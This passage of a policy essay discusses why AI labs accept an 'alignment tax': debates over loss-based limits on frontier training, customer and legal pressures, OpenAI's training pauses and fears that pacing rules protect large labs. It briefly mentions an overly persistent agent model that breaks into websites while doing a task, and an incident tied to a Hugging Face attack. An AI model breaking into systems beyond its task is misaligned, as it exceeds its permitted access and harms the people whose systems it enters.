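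The proposal works only if somebody can tell whether a lab's safeguards are good and stop the lab if they aren't. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs followed the rules, or what would happen if one didn't.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Labs could also game it easily, and a limit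 on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

Kaplan's last objection resembles a result from Gan's model, where labs that must spend more on safety also put more compute into capability research. When a rule restricts only one way of getting ahead, competitors turn to the others. A limit would work better if it covered the research itself. IFP suggests identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and rewarding companies for moving compute and staff out of that research and into safety work or products for customers. A company that moved compute into products would lose speed but earn more money, so it would depend less on its competitors' restraint than if it left the compute idle.

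### Other reasons to pay

Companies may accept an alignment tax for reasons unrelated to preventing a catastrophe, most obviously to satisfy customers. A business doesn't want an agent that breaks into websites while doing its accounts, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back a model that was too persistent. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT for similar reasons. Alignment taxes that customers gladly accept are likely to survive any race, but we can learn little from them about safeguards whose benefits customers can't see.

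Companies also accept an alignment tax because of laws and the fear of lawsuits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Anthropic's support for transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models and government power to block dangerous ones. A legal requirement makes the tax easier to accept because competitors face it too. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". These liabilities fall on the company that causes the harm, as Tan recommended, but they are far too small to reflect the damage of a global catastrophe.

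OpenAI also had a practical reason to slow down. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left the company short of compute, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run frees chips for paying customers, so the pause may have cost OpenAI less than it seemed. The shortage explains the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI had already paid to train that model and was weeks from releasing it.

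Finally, some alignment taxes are so small that a company hardly has to decide whether to accept them. The lower-overhead classifiers are probably in this group, as are most of the controls in the White House accord. The clearest evidence of willingness to accept a tax would be a company keeping a safeguard that slows it down, even though neither its customers nor the law requires the safeguard and its rivals don't adopt it. Anthropic's promise to pause was meant to be such a safeguard, but the company withdrew it because of competition. OpenAI's pauses in training now come closest, but they were responses to incidents that had already brought the company bad publicity and legal trouble.

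### Whether pacing protects the largest companies

Some critics think the biggest companies want to slow down because doing so would protect them from competition. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) argues that Amodei's call, which Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed, let the largest labs present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules. Smaller competitors would then face compliance costs that the large labs can easily absorb. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs had already complained in August that Washington was keeping its rules for frontier models private.

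The concern about fixed costs is reasonable, since the $25 million that Alexander allowed for testing would be a quarter of the cost of a $100 million model. Rules can avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing applies only above a threshold of compute, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly insisted that regulation should spare young companies that aren't at the frontier. IFP likewise recommends that pacing measures neither penalise cautious labs nor concentrate power in a few companies.

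Unlike a testing fee, a limit on speed at the frontier that applied only to the leaders would give smaller companies time to catch up and reduce the leaders' advantage. It would protect the leaders only if it also kept the followers from advancing, or if the leaders used the pause to save money and raise prices together. The details of a rule therefore matter more than who proposed it.

The companies' support for joint limits doesn't reveal their motives. Every lab in Gan's model does better under a common rule than by racing, so a company that cared only about its own profits could want such a rule, and so could one that wanted to avoid competition. A better test would be whether the leading companies would accept stricter limits than those placed on the companies trailing them.
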